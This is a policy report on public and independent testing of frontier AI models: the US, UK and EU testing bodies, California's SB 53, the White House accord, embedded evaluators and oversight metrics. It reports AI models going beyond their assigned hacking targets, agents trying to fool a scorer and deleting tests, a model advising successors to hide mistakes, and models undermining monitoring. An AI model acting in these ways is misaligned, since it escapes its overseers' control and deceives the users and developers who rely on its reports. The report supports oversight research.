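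What a test score means depends on the access evaluators have to the model. Suppose a developer lets them test the public version, whose filter blocks 85 of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves ten of the other 15. It scores 10%, but without the filter it might have solved two-thirds of the tasks. The 10% fairly describes what an ordinary customer could do with the product, but it badly understates what a thief could do with stolen weights or what the company's own agents could do with an unfiltered internal copy.

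### The American testing centre

The main US tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The current name fits an order Trump signed in September 2026. According to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

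CAISI has had good access to models. In May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

Money is much scarcer. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Repeating METR's assessment of Anthropic every quarter at four companies would take about ten of those people, or $2.5 million. Human baselines for 20 month-long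 tasks would cost another $1.44 million, on the assumptions used earlier. Together, these two jobs would use 39% of the budget before the centre had tested whether any model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Its leadership has also been unstable. A former Anthropic researcher took over in April 2026, and within days the White House asked him to resign. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, some officials thought this stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's head, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job. Technical staff can keep testing without a permanent director, but nobody's main job is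 to secure the centre's funding, negotiate with developers and defend unwelcome findings.

In June, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down the May announcement. The centre kept testing models and advising agencies, so the halt did not directly reduce what the government could learn. It mainly affected people outside government, who can't challenge the centre's assessments without seeing them. Outsiders have challenged assessments that METR published. Congress began asking about the halt in August, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

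The latest change is in who the centre's staff report to. As of 12 October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, carried by CNA. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

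Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

Both readings may be correct. An evaluator who works beside the president's advisers may find it easier to get a dangerous release delayed, but harder to say publicly that the advisers ignored a warning. If the centre published its reports, outsiders could compare its findings with the government's decisions, which would help them judge which effect is stronger. An informal reporting line also leaves it unclear who may change a finding. So far there is better evidence for the loss of independence,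 because the centre has stopped publishing, while the extra money is still only hoped for.

### An order with a secret yardstick

Trump signed the order that prompted the halt, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

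The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so they can strengthen their defences. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days.

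Thirty days is enough to run an existing test many times, but it is short for building a new one or running an experiment that has to recruit people. The order also leaves a large gap on automated AI research, because its benchmark covers only cyber ability and the access period is tied to a planned release. A company could use a model internally for months to build a successor without starting the 30-day period.

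In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy has a purpose, because a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes.

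Agencies met their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what its framework for testing AI models contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

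Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had by then sued federal agencies for the records, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost all of them were redacted. The pages did show that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

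On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that were unclear, including which models it covers. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones they set, which concern the companies' own controls and auditors and include no date for publishing the framework.

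### Britain's larger institute

The UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, if the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of its budget. In 2025, the institute reported having more than 100 technical staff. Developers voluntarily give it models before release, but no British law lets it demand them.

Two of the institute's 2026 evaluations suggest what a body of this size can do. In the first, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. The institute gave the model hacking tasks in a fully simulated environment and recorded whether it kept to its assigned targets. In more than a quarter of runs, Astra attacked other targets without being asked to, through software they relied on. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that this was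 several times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such a test needs early access to an unfiltered model, staff who can build a convincing network of fake targets, and enough runs to compare two models. The test measures what a model tends to do, so the result could mislead if Astra detected that the simulation was a test. The institute still published the result, which was unflattering to a company whose cooperation it needs.

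The second was a persuasion experiment conducted with researchers at Oxford. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised much more in real-money donations than professional canvassers. A comparison with experts takes months of recruitment and careful design, and no automated benchmark could replace it.

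The two evaluations show that a state body can do difficult, original work when it has the staff, money and access. This makes it less plausible that American public testing is weak because of something inherent in government. Neither evaluation tests whether people still understand how AI companies build their models.

### The European Union's legal powers

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If those don't show whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming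 interface or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers remove one weakness of voluntary testing, which is that a developer can stop inviting evaluators it dislikes.

Staffing is the obvious constraint. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. These staff also have to implement the rest of the Act and promote European AI. In 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for loss of control. Contractors can fill gaps in expertise quickly, but the office still needs people who can judge whether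 a contractor's test is sound.

The first uses of the new powers may also be hard for outsiders to see. The Act allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before formally requesting information, and the company may concede at that stage.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Shared with the office's other work |
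| Staff | No permanent director | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About 140 planned, only some technical |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it for models on the EU market |
| Published results | Stopped in June 2026 | Continue | Depend on the case |

The EU's powers have a gap similar to the American order's, because they mainly cover models that companies put on the European market. These powers are much harder to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, even if that model is helping to build the next one.

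### Relying on the companies being tested

All three bodies depend on the companies they examine, most directly for access to the models themselves. Where access is voluntary, evaluators see only what developers choose to submit. Suppose companies finish ten models, two of which would fail a safety test. If the companies suspect this and submit only the other eight, the testing body will truthfully report a pass rate of 100%. A body may also soften a harsh report if it fears losing access to the next model.

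Evaluators need expertise in frontier training, but many of the people who understand it best work at the companies whose systems they test, or have recently left. Hiring them is probably the fastest way for a government to learn, but habits from their old employers, and friendships or shares they still have there, may affect their judgement. Hiring them also carries a political risk. As the brief appointment of the former Anthropic researcher shows, the public can lose a qualified official because of a quarrel between the government and one company.

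Evidence is the hardest resource for a government to replace. Governments can rent computing power and train their own staff, but only OpenAI held the records of why its employees did not act on the early warnings before the Hugging Face breach. METR had to leave out most of its best evidence on Anthropic. As AI systems do more of the research, more of the relevant evidence will be in agents' logs on company servers. A state body that can't read those logs has to accept the company's summary, which another AI system may have written.

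Companies also influence governments' capacity to test AI systems. In June, OpenAI called for the American centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's ability to run sophisticated tests. OpenAI may well want better testing, but it also had a working relationship with the centre at a time when security agencies it knew less well were gaining control of reviews. Its support raises the question of how a better-funded centre would stay independent, though that is not a good reason to leave the centre underfunded.

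Governments also depend on one another. The British institute needs the cooperation of frontier developers, most of which are American and subject to US rules. Conner leaves open whether the secret US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, the best-resourced of these testers, could lose early access for reasons unrelated to its work.

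### Proposals for stronger testing

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the existing public institutes. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. Bringing the American centre up to the British level would cost about $70 million more a year, a trivial sum for the federal government, but money alone would not restore its reports or give it a director. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever runs it, could slow deployment and hold back innovation.

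The Federation of American Scientists would instead use research centres that the government already funds for defence work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. The centres would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would give the NSA's judgements an outside check without making the benchmark public. But the centres depend on defence contracts, so they might find it harder to contradict the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, than OpenAI. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days, though the federation considers this manageable.

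Governments could also license private firms to oversee AI companies, as legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and the licensed firms would work to secure them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Private firms could pay competitive salaries and revise their tests faster than a ministry can.

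The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities from issuers who were paying them. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would have to catch weak verifiers, so it would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad test. Licensing might reduce the number of public evaluators a country needs, but the country would still need some.

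A new agency with its own legal powers could demand models and records, and an act of Congress could partly protect its leaders from sudden dismissal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics suspected that it would favour large companies, which can handle the paperwork more easily, over new competitors. A new agency would also take time to create and would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as other employers.

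Governments would share the cost of testing if they did it together. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and a network of ten institutes has since run joint exercises. Institutes can divide up the risks they test for, or repeat one another's work to find mistakes. But secrecy limits what they can share. A classified American benchmark is of little use to a European evaluator, and if one government stops publishing, its partners may be unable to check its work.

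### Power without published rules

Each of these remedies would give a public body more influence over what companies may release. Critics across the political spectrum argue that the US government already has too much of this influence and too few rules for using it.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use for nineteen days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release.

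*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the company-by-company interventions as a "shadow AI policy".

Some of these critics accept reviewing models before release. De Mooy calls it reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The critics object that nobody can tell a justified intervention from a favour or a punishment. An administration could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give early access to its political friends. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block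 a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. None of this is evidence that the administration has done any of these things, but secrecy would make them hard to detect.

The courts offer less protection when a company agrees to a government request, because the company then has no order to challenge. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from Congress, and that judges would quickly block one. But after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request.

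The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules. Under its proposal, the president could temporarily restrict a dangerous model but would have to disclose the decision. Courts could review the decision, and Congress might also be able to override it.

Under De Mooy's proposal, the government could publish the level of capability that triggers a review of an AI model and keep the test questions secret. She points out that it has long published the thresholds at which export controls apply, such as the length of encryption keys, while classifying its own methods of assessment.

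A capability threshold would need frequent revision as models improve, but rules about who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal would last much longer. The government could publish those rules now without revealing anything about its benchmark.

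## What developers must show to outsiders

Most duties to tell outsiders about a new AI model begin when a company releases it. By then the company may have used the model internally for months to write code, run experiments and train a successor. Under such a duty, a company that finishes a model in January and releases it in July doesn't have to tell outsiders about it until July, when the successor may be nearly finished. Outsiders may hear nothing about a model that is never released, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

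Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught that breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model. For example, a test of the model alone can't reveal that the company's monitors miss some of the places where staff use it. Outsiders who want to judge AI research automation therefore need to know which models a company uses internally and how its staff check those models' work.

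### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

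These large developers must publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must address catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, although the company may redact trade secrets and security details. The law specifically mentions the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new model before they make it available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or at another reasonable interval, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.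 If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly summaries.

The summaries may also leave out much of what matters for oversight. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company whose engineers no longer understand its training code doesn't have to mention this unless an assessment that the company itself designs and carries out links the problem to an incident of that size.

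Incident reports reach the state faster. According to the research group Brookings, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries, and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could disagree about whether this law required OpenAI to report it.

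California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's plans, though the publicity might.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from a research group led by the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California is putting the law into practice. It describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The researchers defend this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to firmer rules that might soon be out of date. Tests of AI models quickly lose their value, so this is a strong argument for disclosure,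 but disclosure works only if someone is able to check the claims.

In the same study, Singer and colleagues identify choices that California has to get right early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state will need a stronger supply of evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the prospect of fully automated AI research. SB 53 gives officials the right to receive information about internal use, but they will need much more than summaries to judge whether people still control the research.

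### Other states and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Singer and colleagues. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

California requires developers to publish their reports, while the EU AI Act requires disclosure directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the European AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They also agree to assess risks throughout development.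 But the model report is due around the time a model reaches the European market, so a company may never submit one for a model it keeps for its own research.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | When | Is internal use covered? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | How it manages catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions | From January 2026, with yearly reviews | Yes | $1 million per violation |
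| SB 53, transparency report | The model's uses, limits and risk assessments | The public | Before third parties get the model | No | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Results of its own risk assessments | State officials, in confidence | Every three months or another reasonable interval | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incidents | State officials, in confidence | Within 15 days, or 24 hours | Yes, if the incident meets the definition | $1 million per violation |
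| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety practices and incidents | The public and state officials | From January 2027 | Modelled on SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework and model reports | The AI Office | Model report around market launch | Partly, for models bound for the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act |
| White House accord | Nothing in public | The company's own board committee | From September 2026 | Yes, training is included | None |

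None of these rules specifically requires a developer to disclose how much AI-written code it merges without anyone reading it, or how often its monitors miss harmful actions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. News coverage refers to this agreement as both the "accord" and the "Joint Commitment".

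Each company commits to monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watching for threats such as models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure managers fix any problems.

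On paper, this goes further into the development process than SB 53 does. But the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. The document doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what the auditor should test or what the board committee must do about a serious finding, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

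Supporters can reply that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful for longer than detailed technical rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Until then, a company can hire a lenient auditor and ignore the findings without breaking any rule the accord creates.

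The signatories had done only part of the work by December. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, CNA reported. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim to" meet by then to review compliance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

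Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators with employee-like access.

Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR this kind of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops or other hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal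 what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators weaker rights. The company is developing three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

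OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' tasks.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
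| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Test models and look for ways to make them misbehave | Paid by Anthropic, at an early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for models that undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | On site for six weeks |
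| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The Apollo pilot is the most relevant to successor models. Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its six evaluators will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide mistakes from users.

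For this work, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, results from training runs (including the models' written reasoning and rewards), and a way to query unfinished versions of models. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

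Suppose 20 people work on a training run and three of them know about a serious problem. If an evaluator picks five of the 20 at random, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the five knows about it. If the company picks the five, the chance may be zero, even if the company isn't trying to hide anything and just picks its most senior or most available staff. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears stronger because the evaluators have roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff.

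*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that they have less access than Altman pledged. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Comparing the partners with employees supports his conclusion, because an employee's access to colleagues isn't normally limited to a list drawn up for one investigation. Still, outside evaluators rarely get to examine a model before its training is finished.

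Most of this work had produced no public findings by early December. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on 13 November, so it could not finish before Christmas. Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March 2027. METR's work at Anthropic had already led to its redacted November assessment of how fast research there is accelerating.

### How deep an audit goes

A company can say that an independent auditor has examined it whether the auditor sent questions to a finished model or spent months with the engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make the difference clear. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show that an evaluation met a baseline of independence, access and transparency.

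| Standard | Length | Access to models and records | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Set for each evaluation | Models, data and documents, but not necessarily code or the development process | Not required |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and its written reasoning | No general right to interviews |
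| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings, unredacted safety cases, records of decisions and past incidents, samples of training data | Interviews across several teams |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Months at least | Deeper than AAL-2 | Interviews |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Enough to detect deception by the company itself | Interviews |

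An AAL-1 auditor could discover that a model cheats on coding tasks by running it with the filters off and reading its reasoning. But the auditor couldn't easily find out whether the company's monitors catch the cheating, or whether engineers ignore the alerts. That requires incident records and conversations with staff, which auditors get from AAL-2 upwards. AAL-2 also includes some continuous monitoring, so its findings should stay current longer than those of a single test.

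Access to source code is less settled. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't require it, and AAL-2 relies mainly on documents, interviews and partial access to the model. OpenAI's pilots go further by offering evaluators source code and monitoring data when an assessment needs them. The pilots are weaker in other respects. Transluce has six weeks, for example, which is closer to the length of an AAL-1 audit, although its staff work on site. METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced an assurance level for any of these engagements.

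Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests, as a minimal starting point, building an audit around specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove in public. A claim such as "our monitors cover every internal workload" is easier to check than a general statement that a company is safe. But a company can choose to offer only claims it expects evaluators to confirm, so evaluators need some freedom to choose their own.

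None of these standards tests whether the people responsible for a model understand how it was built.

### Secrecy and publication

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Giving evaluators deep access also adds people who could leak secrets or have their accounts stolen. Having them work on the company's hardware, at its premises, reduces that risk.

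Information essential to judging a risk can also be commercially sensitive. For its November assessment, METR needed figures on the growth of Anthropic's computing power, which a competitor would also find useful. One source told Reuters that such overlaps lead to disputes and redactions. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open.

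Trade secrets are a much better reason to keep information from the public than from an auditor, who can read the evidence in a secure room and publish a conclusion, along with a description of anything they could not see or publish. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers can then tell whether an auditor looked and found nothing or was not allowed to look. They still can't check the conclusion itself unless a second auditor or a regulator sees the same evidence.

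State disclosure has a similar weakness. Incident reports and internal-use summaries under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill-tracking service Plural. Each year from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals. These could show that incidents are becoming more common, but researchers won't be able to check how a particular company described an incident.

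Employees could correct a misleading report if they felt free to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute could make remaining staff more cautious even if the dismissals were justified. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but an engineer may not know whether talking to an evaluator qualifies for protection.

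### Who pays the auditors, and who can do the work

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that test, Accenture is a poor choice of evaluator. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators also shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it could lose a valuable partner by publishing a damaging report.

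Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, though the company would still control access. Regulators could assign auditors, or developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes. Either would make an auditor's next contract depend less on a favourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a workable business model.

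Even with funding, there may not be enough qualified people. The companies rely on a handful of small evaluation groups, one of which, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If each of the accord's six signatories hosted only two teams of six, they would need 72 specialists who understand frontier training, can spot a misleading test and are willing to forgo working for the developers. California's lawmakers have considered a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405) and official recognition for independent verification bodies (SB 813). A register would make it easier to exclude unqualified auditors, but it wouldn't increase the number of qualified ones.

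The small pool also makes independence harder. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's study of SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, including to the state, but they also mean that an evaluator may be hoping for a job at the company under review. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which limit this problem but shrink the pool further.

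Courts can compel evidence that a voluntary evaluator cannot demand. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over internal records and its employees to testify under oath, though this may take years and the court could seal much of the evidence.

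## Testing whether people still understand the work

An outside auditor can confirm that a company's monitors run and that someone approved every change. But as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out, people can approve an agent's output while understanding nothing about it. Researchers have proposed that companies measure the state of oversight over time, or stop work that no responsible person can explain.

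### Measuring oversight over time

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects. Five of them are the most useful for judging oversight.

| Metric | What the company records | What it can reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI suggested the options, analysed the data, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged | Whether people still make the large choices, such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's part, and the answers don't show whether the decision was good |
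| Researchers' time | The share of working time spent on each activity, including reading AI output, as classified by software that sees the screen | How much checking people do | Time is a poor guide to attention, and the software misses thinking done away from the desk |
| Defects by level of review | For a random sample of AI outputs, how people reviewed each one, which faults turned up, and when | Whether review catches faults | Some faults never come to light |
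| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, manipulate tests or hide misbehaviour | How much oversight the systems need | The count falls if models get better at hiding |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Where no person has to look | Managers may grant exceptions freely, or approve without reading |

Some of these figures are easy to misread, because researchers can spend more time on oversight while giving each piece of output less attention. If they used to spend 10% of their time reading AI output and now spend 20%, but their agents produce eight times as much, each piece gets a quarter of the attention it used to.

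Total defect counts can make code review look harmful when it helps. Suppose two batches of code are the same size and have 50 defects each. Reviewers find 30 defects in the first batch before it is merged, while the second is merged unread. Users later find a fifth of the remaining defects in each batch, which is four in the first and ten in the second. The company then knows of 34 defects in the reviewed code and only ten in the unreviewed code. Counting only the defects found after merging gives four against ten, which is why Chan and colleagues want companies to record when each defect was found.

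The number of incidents reported depends on how an incident is defined. An agent that deletes a test may be cheating or may have misread its instructions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest recording the likely cause of each incident, including how goal-directed the behaviour seemed.

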